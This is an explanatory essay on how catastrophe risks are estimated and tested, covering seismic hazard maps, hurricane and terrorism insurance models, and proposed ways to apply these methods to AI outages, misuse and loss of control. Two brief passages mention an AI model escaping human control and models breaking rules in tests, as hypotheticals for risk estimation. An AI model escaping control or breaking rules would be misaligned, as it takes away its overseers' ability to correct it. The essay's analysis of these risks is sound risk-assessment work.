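Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) go furthest in their criticism, in *Why Is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) Still Used?* They object that nobody has ever validated the method by objective testing, although governments have relied on it for almost 50 years. One defender had written of its success in "countless studies", which they suspect meant only that clients and regulators had accepted the results. They also object to the word "probability", because the Gutenberg–Richter rule summarises how often earthquakes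 of each size have occurred, and they see no basis in physics for treating those frequencies as the chances of future earthquakes.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied to Geller and Stein in *Have Recent Earthquakes Exposed Flaws in or Misunderstandings of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis?* They accuse the critics of confusing observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how hard the ground will shake. A tally of deadly earthquakes is a poor test of a shaking map because deaths also depend on how many people live nearby and in what buildings, and some earthquakes should occur in low-hazard areas if those areas cover much of a country. Iervolino (2013) argues in *Probabilities and Fallacies* that individual earthquakes cannot validate hazard maps. By the same reasoning, one instance of shaking above the mapped level cannot refute a map that gives such shaking a small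 chance.

In *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) recommend severe tests to detect ontological errors. An ontological error is a mistake in how a model represents the system and its uncertainties, as opposed to uncertainty that the model already includes. The tests should preferably use predictions that the analyst has not already adjusted to the test data. Marzocchi and Jordan say that pessimists underrate how well such tests can separate predictable from unpredictable behaviour.

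Defenders of the hazard maps are right that a single earthquake proves little about a map's accuracy, but the critics have the stronger case on the history. Engineers were designing buildings from these maps long before anyone systematically compared the maps with later shaking.

### Pooling many sites

Observing a single site takes too long to test a hazard map. By the 3/T rule for records with no events, a site would need about 1,400 years without shaking above its mapped 475-year level before anyone could say with 95% confidence that the level was too high. But a map covers thousands of sites, and if it is accurate, about 10% of them should experience shaking above their 475-year level in any 50 years. For 1,000 independent sites, the expected count is 100, and chance would rarely take it below 80 or above 120.

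Neighbouring sites are not independent, because one earthquake shakes them all. Brooks (2019) gives the correction in *Assessing the Performance of Earthquake Hazard Maps*. If N sites each have a probability p of exceeding the mapped level, the variance of the number that do is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ̄]

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of sites. With an average correlation of only 0.1, the term in square brackets is about 101 for 1,000 sites. The thousand sites then carry about as much information as ten independent ones, which would be expected to produce a single exceedance in 50 years.

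Brooks compared several maps with records of shaking. The table shows the expected and actual shares of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level.

| Map | Period compared | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2,475-year level | about 2,200 years | 59% | 0.25% |
| Japan, 475-year level | 1498–2007 | 66% | 27% |
| Japan, 2,475-year level | 1498–2007 | 19% | about 12% |
| Central and eastern US, 100-year level | 2016 | 1% | 1.7% |
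| Central and eastern US, 100-year level | 2017 | 1% | 2.9% |

On the Italian map, 471 of 800 sites should have exceeded the mapped level of shaking, but only two did. If the sites were independent, the probability of a result that far off would be about 10⁻¹⁷⁹. With an average correlation of 0.37 between sites, the difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. Brooks chose such values only for illustration, so whether the result counts against the map depends on a correlation that nobody has measured. Old records may also be missing some of the shaking.

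A hazard map can overstate the hazard in general and still miss the worst disaster, as Japan's did. Critics attacked the map after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake for understating the danger, but over five centuries the mapped levels were too high for most of the country. Including the 2011 shaking narrows the gap between the map and the record at the 475-year level from 39 percentage points to 34.

Stein and colleagues had proposed judging maps against a crude alternative, as meteorologists judge a forecast against the average weather for the date. *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps* (Brooks, Stein and Spencer, 2016) compared Japan's official map with one that gave every place the same hazard, the median of the official map. The uniform map came closer to the right number of exceedances, but the official map better matched the strength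 of shaking place by place. The official map's pattern was informative, but its general level was too high, and lowering all its values slightly would have improved both scores.

The mapmakers knew about many of the earthquakes in the record, so these comparisons with the past are not true tests. The results also vary with the period and the data. In *Validation of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan*, Ishikawa, Okumura and colleagues (2011) made maps for 30-year periods starting in 1890, 1920, 1950 and 1980, and found them consistent with the shaking people had experienced.

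The American maps did undergo a true test. Oil and gas companies in and around Oklahoma had been injecting waste water underground, and since 2008 this had set off so many earthquakes that the hazard approached California's. Because the companies could change their injection rates at any time, the USGS began making maps that each covered only one year, and it inferred the earthquake rates from recent activity. Brooks checked the maps against reports the public sent in during the same year.

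The 2016 map did well. Shaking exceeded the mapped level at 1.7% of the 25,454 reporting sites, compared with the expected 1%. But in the Oklahoma region 168 of the 172 exceedances came from a single earthquake, so the test rested on far fewer earthquakes than sites. The overall figure for 2017 combines two large errors that partly cancel. Around Oklahoma, shaking exceeded the mapped level at only 8 of 3,410 sites, about a quarter of the expected number. In Montana, an unexpectedly large earthquake caused exceedances at more than 20% of the reporting sites in its area. Brooks simulated 2017 many times using the mapmakers' assumptions and found that shaking as weak as that year's was very unlikely to occur by chance. The shaking was probably weaker because companies had injected less water, under pressure from regulators and the market. The assumption that earthquake rates would stay constant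 had failed within a year, and testing revealed the failure almost as quickly.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Nobody can run such a test on an estimate of one in a million a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask in *Probing the Improbable* what a reader should make of a figure like that. Their answer is that an analyst who calculates a tiny probability has calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

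P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. The model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. The probability that the model is right and the catastrophe happens is 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a million. The probability that the model is wrong and the catastrophe happens is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the model's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the model's figure tenfold would reduce the total by less than 1%.

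To judge whether a 1% chance of a serious flaw is reasonable, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff make arithmetic errors in dosing in about 1–2% of cases. Arithmetic was not the problem with the hazard estimates at Tohoku, however. A paper can also go wrong in its background theory or in how it applies that theory, so Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculation separately.

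Doubt about a model could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is already close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. Yucca Mountain is a partial exception, because correcting the model there lowered the estimated probability of extreme shaking. The argument is stronger when nobody has an independent reason, such as the limited strength of rock, to think the event impossible.

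A more practical weakness of the formula is that P(X|not A) is usually a guess. If the chance of catastrophe under a wrong model were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total in the example would be two in a million. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is overconfident than for replacing it. It also suggests looking for a second argument, which can greatly reduce the chance of error but, as with safeguards, only if the two do not share a weakness. At Tohoku, the 1980 rule and the earthquake history were both limited by the same short record.

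The Tohoku map can serve as an example because a rival model existed, in which a magnitude 9 earthquake strikes every 350 years. Suppose a reader in 2010 had given that model a 10% chance of being right and assumed that any such earthquake would cause the damaging shaking. The 30-year probability of that shaking would have been 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 0.9%, nine times the map's 0.1%. A logic tree could have included the rival model as a branch, but the "not A" term is also meant to cover models that nobody has thought of.

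For AI, the argument applies mostly to reassuring estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If someone estimates 10%, a small chance of error makes little difference, and a large chance could lower the figure as easily as raise it. But suppose a developer argued that a new model had a one in a million chance of escaping human control. If the argument had a 5% chance of being flawed, and the chance of escape given a flaw were one in a thousand, the total chance of escape would be about one in 20,000. A 5% chance of a flaw seems low, given how little experience anyone has with such arguments.

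### What could be tested for AI

Companies that use AI are the obvious equivalent of sites on a map. There are many of them, but they are highly correlated because they share models. If the average correlation between 10,000 companies were 0.2, they would provide as much information about AI outages as five independent companies.

Pooling forecasts would be better. An analyst could use one method to estimate, for each of 20 AI providers, the outage length that the provider has a 10% chance of exceeding in the coming year. If the estimates were accurate, about two providers should exceed theirs. If the providers were also independent, the chance of five or more doing so would be only 4%, so that result would count against the method. Shared data centres would weaken the test, just as shared earthquakes weaken tests of seismic hazard estimates. Forecasts for each quarter over two years would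 give 160 results instead of 20, though the quarters would not be fully independent either.

For misuse, analysts could test the early branches of an event tree, such as the share of AI-written phishing messages that will get past filters next year, or how soon criminals will adopt a newly released capability. For loss of control, they could predict how often the next model will break a rule in a specified set of tests, and publish the prediction before anyone runs the tests. Analysts should not put much trust in a complicated model unless it forecasts better than a simple rule. The rule might be that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's count of AI incidents, 453 in 2025, will rise by 50%, to about 680.

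The Oklahoma maps show that a forecast's good score can go out of date within a year when people control the process being forecast. A forecast of AI incidents also has to specify in advance which reports will count.

Even a long run of good scores would leave forecasts of the largest events untested. The Japanese committee could have forecast magnitude 7 earthquakes accurately for decades and still been wrong about magnitude 9. Analysts therefore need to write down what their models exclude and watch for counterexamples anywhere in the world. The Sumatra earthquake was a counterexample for Japan six years before Tohoku. Similarly, an insurer might assume that two AI providers will never fail together. If two providers went down at once because they shared a data centre, even for an hour and at little cost, the insurer would know that the assumption was false.

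## Hurricane Andrew and the models insurers adopted after it

Japan's hazard map failed because its makers were wrong about the earthquakes, whereas American insurers underestimated hurricane losses even though good storm records were available. The weather service's records went back to 1900, but insurers set their prices from their own past claims and kept poor records of what they insured. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew cost them about twice what they had thought the worst hurricane could cost.

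### Pricing from thirty years of claims

Insurers sold hurricane cover as part of ordinary homeowners' policies. Many priced it with a procedure from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which pools insurers' statistics. *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads*, by Bradshaw and Homan, described the procedure a few months before Andrew. An actuary took about 30 years of claims in one state and divided each year's wind claims by that year's other claims. A year counted as exceptional if this ratio was above both 0.25 and 1.5 times the median. The actuary then removed the excess from that year and spread it over the whole period as a surcharge.

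In Connecticut, the only exceptional year between 1961 and 1989 was 1985, the year of Hurricane Gloria, and the surcharge came to 1.4%. When Bradshaw and Homan added one hypothetical year with a simulated storm of the strength expected once in 50 years, the surcharge rose to 3.8%.

They also pointed out that the procedure treated Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989, as a once-in-30-years storm, though experts thought a storm like it came once a century or less often. In Florida the procedure understated the risk, since most experts thought the state had just had its quietest 30 years. Intense hurricanes struck the United States a third less often from 1960 to 1994 than in the 60 years before, according to the counts in *Incorporating a Hurricane Model into Property Ratemaking*, by Burger, Fitzgerald and colleagues.

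Reinsurers had even less information. A broker told Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that reinsurers saw insured values by state, and that figures by county would have been "crazy granular". Insurers had once marked their policies on maps with pins, but most stopped in the 1960s and 1970s because it was slow and no catastrophe had come, according to Churney and Ma (2012) of the modelling firm AIR. Many instead estimated their possible hurricane losses from premium income. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2016), the industry believed that the worst hurricane anywhere on the coast would cost it $7 billion.

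### An estimate nobody believed

Karen Clark founded AIR (Applied Insurance Research) in 1987 to sell computer simulations of catastrophes. Before the 1992 hurricane season, its model showed that a major hurricane hitting Miami could cost insurers more than $30 billion. Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami on 24 August, and within hours AIR told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion.

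In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark recalls that she took a few hours to find the courage to send the figure, partly because she didn't fully believe it herself. An underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, asked how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could cost. The industry predicted losses of about $4 billion to $5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022). The claims took months to settle, and the insured loss came to $15.5 billion.

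*Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) counts nine insurers that failed as a direct result of Hurricane Andrew. Eight were Florida companies, each with between $1.4 million and $4.4 million of surplus capital. A state fund then charged the surviving insurers for the failed companies' unpaid claims, which bankrupted a tenth insurer. *When Andrew Returns* (Insurance Journal, 2026) gives two higher counts, an official one of at least 11 failures and an industry institute's of at least 16 during 1992 and 1993.

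Andrew made AIR's reputation, but the $13 billion estimate tested only the part of the model that calculates a storm's damage. The storm had already arrived, so AIR didn't need to know how often such storms occur. Its estimate could have been the same even if the model's hurricane rates had been wrong by a factor of ten.

### The storms were the same but the coast was not

In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, published in November 1992, Clark argued that Andrew should have surprised nobody. Its maximum winds were nearly the same as Hugo's, but the Miami area had almost four times as many people as Charleston, near where Hugo came ashore in South Carolina. Andrew cost insurers 3.7 times as much as Hugo, which had cost them about $4.2 billion. The two ratios are close partly by luck, since neither storm hit its city directly, but they show how little an insurer could learn from Hugo's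 claims without also counting the people in a storm's path.

Clark had made the general argument six years earlier in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). She noted that the 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 money. Some researchers thought that the same earthquake in the 1980s could cost more than $30 billion, because the city had far more property by then. Old claims are least useful for the rarest disasters, since people have the most time to build between them.

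The same thing was happening on the hurricane coasts. Burger and colleagues report that population density on the South Atlantic coast rose more than 120% between 1960 and 1990, three times the national rate. Lecomte and Gahagan put the value of insured coastal property in Florida at $333 billion in 1980 and $872 billion in 1993. Premiums grew more slowly than the value of the property they covered, so insurers who used premiums to measure exposure underestimated it by more each year.

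### Inside a catastrophe model

A *catastrophe model* is a simulation that combines an event catalogue, exposed assets, damage functions and policy terms to produce a distribution of losses. Clark's 1986 paper describes an early one.

The event catalogue is a long list of imaginary storms. Clark fitted a probability distribution to the number of hurricanes that struck the United States each year from 1900 to 1985, and the computer drew a number from it for each simulated year. For each hurricane, it drew a landfall point, a central pressure, a radius of strongest winds, a forward speed and a direction. Some stretches of coast had no hurricane on record. To avoid treating them as safe, Clark averaged the counts over neighbouring stretches, much as Cornell had given an unrecorded fault the earthquake rate of a similar one. Meteorologists set limits on the values so that the computer could not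 produce impossible storms. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a rival firm, later built a catalogue more systematically, by combining six pressures, three speeds, three directions and four landfall points for each of 31 stretches of coast. This gave 6,696 hurricanes, each with its own probability.

For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured property. The exposure file lists each property's location, value and type of construction. A *vulnerability function* converts wind speed to a damage ratio, which is the cost of repairs divided by the cost of replacing the building. Engineers fit these functions to laboratory tests, damage surveys and past claims. Repair costs can rise faster than physical damage. Clark says a high-rise with 5% damage may cost 20% of its replacement value to repair.

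Finally, the model applies the policy terms. Suppose a gust does damage equal to 20% of the value of a $300,000 house, or $60,000. If the owner pays the first $6,000, the insurer pays $54,000. The model repeats this for every policy and adds up the results for the storm. Because the same simulated storm hits all the insured houses, the total accounts for linked losses without a separate estimate of the correlation between houses.

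Errors can still be linked, because all the damage ratios may be too low, perhaps because builders ignored the building code, as investigators found after Andrew. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, and the error in the model's loss estimate for each has a standard deviation of $10,000. The standard deviation of the total is $1 million if the errors are independent, but $100 million if they are perfectly correlated. RMS's tables therefore list independent and correlated uncertainty separately.

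Clark thought that storm patterns changed slowly, and she described her storm distributions as "stable (time independent)". The properties and their values change quickly, so they were inputs that the insurer could replace every year. Storm patterns are not perfectly stable, however. Lecomte and Gahagan describe active and quiet periods lasting two or three decades or longer, and Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) estimates that warming since 1900 has raised hurricane wind speeds by 2.75%. Losses rise much faster than wind speeds, so modellers have to adjust the old records.

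### From a list of events to a price

*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) explains the two main forms of model output. An *event loss table* has a row for each event, with its annual rate and expected loss. A *year loss table* lists the events that happen in each of thousands of simulated years, so it looks like a much longer version of an ordinary claims history.

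Here is an event loss table for an imaginary insurer whose model contains only three events.

| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| B | 0.02 | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| C | 0.004 | $50 billion | $0.2 billion |

The last column adds up to the *average annual loss*, $0.5 billion. An insurer that charges less than this loses money in the long run, and it has to charge more to cover its expenses and the cost of holding capital.

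The total loss S in a year is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of events in the year and follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each X is the loss from one event, drawn independently of N and of the other losses. This is the *compound Poisson* model. The mean of S is λE[X], and its variance is λE[X²]. Here λ is 0.124, the sum of the rates, and each event that occurs is A, B or C with probabilities proportional to their rates.

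The chance of a year with no event is e^(−0.124), or 88%. The standard deviation of the annual loss is √12.1, or about $3.5 billion, seven times the mean. Most of the standard deviation comes from C, which an insurer could easily go a century without seeing.

The *exceedance curve* gives the chance that losses pass each level in a year. In this example the insurer has an 11.7% chance of an event costing at least $1 billion, a 2.4% chance of one costing at least $10 billion, and a 0.4% chance of one costing $50 billion. The *1-in-200 loss* is the level that losses have a 0.5% chance of passing in a year. For single events it is $10 billion, because the chance of a larger one is only 0.4%. For the year's total losses it is $11 billion, because A and B sometimes happen in the same year.

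Insurers use the single-event curve to decide how much reinsurance to buy, and the annual curve to judge whether they could survive several disasters in a year. European rules require them to hold enough capital to cover losses in a 1-in-200 year. Homer and Li report that the rating agency AM Best asks for the 1-in-100 loss from wind and the 1-in-250 loss from earthquakes.

The 1-in-200 loss doesn't measure how large losses could be in worse years. In the example, the largest event in each of the worst 0.5% of years averages about $42 billion, four times the 1-in-200 figure. Clark warned in 2016 that executives often mistook the 1-in-100 loss for the loss from a "100-year" hurricane. Much of the Texas coast is nearly empty, and models estimate the state's 1-in-100 loss at about $40 billion. But a hurricane of 100-year strength could cost more than $150 billion if it came ashore at a particularly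 damaging point near Houston or Galveston.

Now suppose C really happens ten times as often, at a rate of 0.04 a year. The average annual loss rises from $0.5 billion to $2.3 billion, and C accounts for 87% of it. The 1-in-200 loss rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, and would do so even if C's rate were only slightly above 0.005 instead of 0.004. No historical record could distinguish those two rates. Both estimates depend most on C's rate, which the insurer knows least about. Even after 100 years without C, the 3/T rule would give an upper bound of 0.03 for its rate, and at that rate the average annual loss would be $1.8 billion.

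Reinsurers can limit this problem by capping what they pay. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of any loss between $5 billion and $15 billion. It pays nothing for A, $5 billion for B and $10 billion for C, so its average annual loss is 0.02 × 5 + 0.004 × 10 = $0.14 billion. If C is ten times as frequent, this rises to $0.5 billion, so the right price more than triples even though the cap limits the payment for each C to $10 billion.

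A reinsurer also has to combine the results of many insurers. Homer and Li warn against drawing a random year separately for each one. If two insurers would both lose $1 billion in the same once-a-century hurricane, separate draws would make a joint loss of $2 billion look like a once-in-10,000-years event. The analyst has to match the tables by year and event so that the same storm hits both insurers.

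### Losses the models missed

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Five days after landfall, Holborn (2005), a reinsurance broker, listed loss estimates from three modelling firms. EQE estimated $9 billion to $17 billion, AIR $12 billion to $26 billion, and RMS $20 billion to $35 billion. These estimates left out the flooding from the broken levees. Eight days later, RMS raised its upper figure to $60 billion. ISO (2005) then published a preliminary total of $34.4 billion for insured property losses.

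*The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the models overestimated the strength of the levees, underestimated how much commercial property was exposed and did not fully account for storm surge. RMS treated the levee flood as a second event that followed the hurricane. A catalogue of hurricanes contains no such event unless someone thinks to add it. Insurers also failed to enter some exposures, such as floating casinos, though Clark told Carrier Management (2015) that this did not explain all the error.

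Insurers had hardly modeled flood risk in Thailand before the floods of 2011, which caused about $12 billion of insured claims. Swiss Re called this the highest freshwater flood loss ever recorded. The river basin floods every year, but Asia Insurance Review reports that the industry had classified Thailand as a country without catastrophe risk. Manufacturers had crowded into industrial parks around Bangkok, including some Japanese companies that had moved production partly to avoid disasters at home (Insurance Journal, 2012). Japan's three largest property insurers knew how dangerous Japan was but had not noticed how much of their exposure had moved abroad, and the floods cost them more than the Tohoku earthquake had seven months earlier.

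### When the models disagree

Modelling firms also disagree about well-studied storms. RMS and Verisk (which now owns AIR) estimate that a repeat of Andrew on the same track would cause about $100 billion of insured losses, while Clark's present firm, KCC, estimates $70 billion. AIR's estimate in 2012 was $56.7 billion. Much of the increase since then must come from new buildings and higher repair costs, but modellers also revise their models, so an insurer's estimated risk can change even if its policies don't.

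These estimates do not cover how often such a storm occurs. Florida created a commission in 1995 to review hurricane models, and insurers there may base their residential prices only on models it accepts. Yet PropertyCasualty360 (2022) reports that loss estimates from the seven accepted models can differ by a factor of two. The commission can reject models with bad science or faulty software, but a century of data is consistent with several different rates for the largest hurricanes.

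Many companies therefore blend models, and Homer and Li show that the result depends on how they blend them. Suppose one model gives event C a rate of 0.004 and another gives it 0.04, and an insurer trusts them equally. If the insurer averages the probabilities, C has a 2.2% chance of happening in a year, so the 1-in-200 loss is $50 billion. If it averages the two models' 1-in-200 losses instead, it gets $30 billion. The second method is common because it is simple, but neither model contains an event that costs $30 billion. Seismologists average the probabilities when they take the mean of a logic tree.

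Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models use the same hurricane records and much the same method. Clark made this criticism in 2016 while selling an alternative, but Bommer and Scherbaum raised the same objection about the branches of logic trees.

Some checking has become easier. *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight* (Mixides, 2026) describes how KCC has compared its estimates with insurers' actual claims since 2018. Hailstorms and tornadoes happen often enough for these comparisons to reveal a bad vulnerability function within a few seasons, but the comparisons are little help in estimating the rate of a hurricane that strikes once in 250 years. Many users also can't check the models themselves. *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?* (Green, 2026) reports that insurers and brokers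 still rely on third parties to explain the models' results.

### A catastrophe model for AI

An insurer could estimate some parts of an AI catastrophe model fairly well. Suppose 2,000 of its customers depend on an AI service, each would lose $100,000 a day without it, and their policies pay from the second day. A five-day outage would then cost the insurer 2,000 × 4 × $100,000, or $800 million. The insurer could ask its customers for the exposure data. It could estimate the vulnerability by asking some of them to switch the service off for an afternoon and measuring how much work stops.

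Nobody can get the rate that way. If such an outage happens once in five years, it adds $160 million to the average annual loss, and if it happens once a century, it adds $8 million. An insurer confident in the $800 million figure would still not know what to charge. It could use the figure to limit its risk, by refusing new customers once a five-day outage would cost more than it could pay. Some insurers tested themselves against single scenarios like this in the 1980s, but Churney and Ma point out that a different scenario may be worse.

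Hazard and exposure are also harder to separate for AI. The value of property in Miami doesn't affect a hurricane's path, but an attacker may choose a target because it is valuable. Even without an attacker, a company that lets an AI agent make payments increases both the amount the agent could lose and the number of chances it has to make a mistake. Changing the exposure therefore also changes how often losses occur. For loss of control, there are no damage surveys or claims from which to fit a vulnerability function.

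Clark could also keep the same storms in her model and update only the properties, whereas an analyst of AI risk has to update both the hazards and what is exposed to them. Exposure is easier to update, and insurers could start recording it now. Verisk lists location, replacement value, occupancy (what people use the building for) and construction type among the building data its models need. A register of AI exposure could follow the same pattern.

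| Property record | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Location | The model, its version, its provider and the data centres it runs in |
| Occupancy | The task, such as drafting emails or approving loans |
| Construction type | Safeguards, such as human approval, spending limits and a way to switch it off |
| Replacement value | Income lost per day without it, and the largest sum it can commit |
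| Storm shutters | A backup model or manual procedure, and the time needed to switch to it |
| Policy terms | Which policies would pay, after how long and up to what limit |

The entry for location has to include indirect use. A firm that has never bought an AI service may have a payroll supplier that depends on one, and its staff may use tools that nobody has approved. An AI register could misrecord these exposures, as insurers' data did with the floating casinos. The model's provider has records of its direct customers, but only the customers know what a stoppage would cost them, so the insurer would need information from both.

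Each entry in the register also needs a date. Insurance Journal reports that property insurers' files still contain out-of-date values and buildings listed under the wrong use 34 years after Andrew, even though buildings change slowly. Without a register, an insurer would have to judge its AI exposure from premiums, as insurers once did with hurricanes. But a premium set in January does not rise when the customer starts using an AI agent to run its claims department in June.

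## Terrorism insurance and the proposal to copy it for AI

Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist may well change targets in response to precautions, such as a building hiring guards. Until 2001 American insurers had little reason to think about this, and ordinary commercial policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks of 11 September cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, two-thirds of which reinsurers repaid, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Most insurers then stopped covering terrorism. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, explains that they considered the possible losses too high for the premiums they charged. According to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report (2026), they also lacked the data to model or price the risk.

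In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers and commits the government to sharing the largest losses. Congress meant the programme to be temporary, to give insurers time to rebuild their capital and improve their models. It has renewed the programme four times, and the current law runs to the end of 2027.

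### How the modelling firms replaced storms with attacks

AIR, RMS and EQECAT, which already modelled natural catastrophes, all released terrorism models in 2002. The firms kept the structure of a hurricane model but filled the event catalogue with attacks, each pairing a target with a weapon. For targets, they listed places that terrorists might want to hit, such as government buildings, airports, stadiums and famous skyscrapers.

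Modelers could estimate the effects of the weapons with engineering methods. Military tests had shown how the pressure from an explosion falls with distance, and weather models could predict where the wind would carry a radioactive cloud. For a truck bomb at a particular address, a model could therefore estimate the damage to every insured building nearby and the number of workers killed or injured.

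The firms had no comparable science for how often attacks would happen. AIR asked a panel of former intelligence and counterterrorism officials to estimate this using the Delphi method. In this method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the other answers, and then revise their own. RMS also consulted experts, but it used game theory to divide the attacks among the targets. Its mathematician Gordon Woo argued in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002) that terrorists weigh the damage they could do against the security they would face, so protecting one building moves some of the danger to others.

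An example shows how game theory produces a probability. Suppose a city has two buildings and can guard only one of them each day. A successful attack would do damage of 100 at building A or 60 at building B, but an attack on a guarded building fails. If the city guards A on a randomly chosen fraction p of days, an attacker can expect to do damage of 100(1 − p) at A or 60p at B. The city does best by making these equal, which gives p = 0.625 and an expected damage of 37.5 at either building. The attacker also has to be unpredictable, and a similar calculation shows that he should choose A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5% of the time. The less valuable building is attacked more often because it is guarded less often.

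These percentages don't measure how often the city will be attacked, so RMS still needed experts to estimate that. The percentages also depend on how much the attacker values each building, which insurance analysts can only guess.

### Why fixed probabilities fail against an adversary

An analyst who treats the 37.5% and 62.5% as fixed, like the landfall rates of hurricanes, might advise the city to guard building A every day. The analyst calculates that attacks on A will fail and that the 62.5% of attacks aimed at B will each do damage of 60, for an average of 37.5 across all attacks. But an attacker who notices the permanent guard at A will always choose B, so the probabilities will no longer hold once the city acts on them, and the average damage will be 60.

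The US National Research Council made this criticism of a real assessment in its 2008 report *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. The department had ranked the risks from 28 biological agents using a long event tree, and experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as though they were random events. The council wanted models in which terrorists watch American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had fixed these problems.

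Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They pointed out that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because the attacker acts on different information. If the defender's experts correctly give each of ten possible attacks on a port a 10% chance of working, an attacker who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success. But an attacker who can research all ten in advance and choose one that works will succeed if any of them does. If the ten are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that would hold up reasonably well against a wide range of attacker behaviour, instead of those that look best under one set of probabilities.

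Defenders of probabilistic methods replied that probabilities can also express uncertainty about a person's choices. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, argued that no single method was likely to be enough, and that event trees remained useful for organising what intelligence experts know. An analyst can also use game theory to model the attacker's choices and put the results into the tree. However, game theory usually assumes that the attacker reasons well and that the analyst knows the attacker's goals, while real terrorists have often been careless and hard to understand.

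Both sides can be right, because they have different users in mind. An insurer has to estimate the probability of an attack to price next year's policies, and selling those policies will hardly affect what terrorists do. But a government's decision about where to put its guards will change the probabilities. Brown and Cox's point probably matters more for AI misuse than it did for terrorism in 2011, because AI can make it easier for an attacker to investigate several methods before choosing one.

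### The Treasury's annual data call

Since 2016 the U.S. Treasury has collected data from insurers every year to see how the terrorism programme is working. Its notice for this year, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), required answers by 15 May from insurers that sell commercial property and casualty cover in lines of business the programme includes. Small insurers with less than $10 million of premiums in those lines are exempt. Most of the forms cover facts such as premiums, policy limits and the location of insured property, but one section describes an imaginary attack. Large American insurers, captives (insurers owned by their own customers) and certain foreign insurers must complete that section, but smaller American insurers don't have to.

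The scenarios are specific. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and wind carried the contamination about 10 kilometres northeast. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and injured workers.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* sets the 2026 scenario in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up 70 metres above the ground, damaging eleven data centres and an electrical substation. Property damage is 100% within 100 metres, 50% from 100 to 300 metres and 25% from 300 to 500 metres. The same group also uses malware to disable all of a large cloud provider's American operations. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, another quarter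 after 36 hours, another after three days and the last after seven.

Each insurer reports its total loss and how it would be divided among its customers, itself, its reinsurers and the government. Under the programme, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million and recover it later through surcharges on commercial policies.

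The insurers' figures for Ashburn add up to about $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from cyber policies. The total for the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, was about $1.5 billion.

The Ashburn total is probably too high as an estimate of what a single attack would cost the whole industry. On the form, each insurer must assume that the failed cloud provider is the one whose failure would cost it the most, and different insurers may assume different providers. Suppose one insurer would lose $3 billion if provider X failed and $1 billion if provider Y failed, and for another insurer the figures are reversed. Both report $3 billion, for a total of $6 billion, but the failure of either provider alone would cost them $4 billion together. The instruction does make sense for testing whether each insurer could survive.

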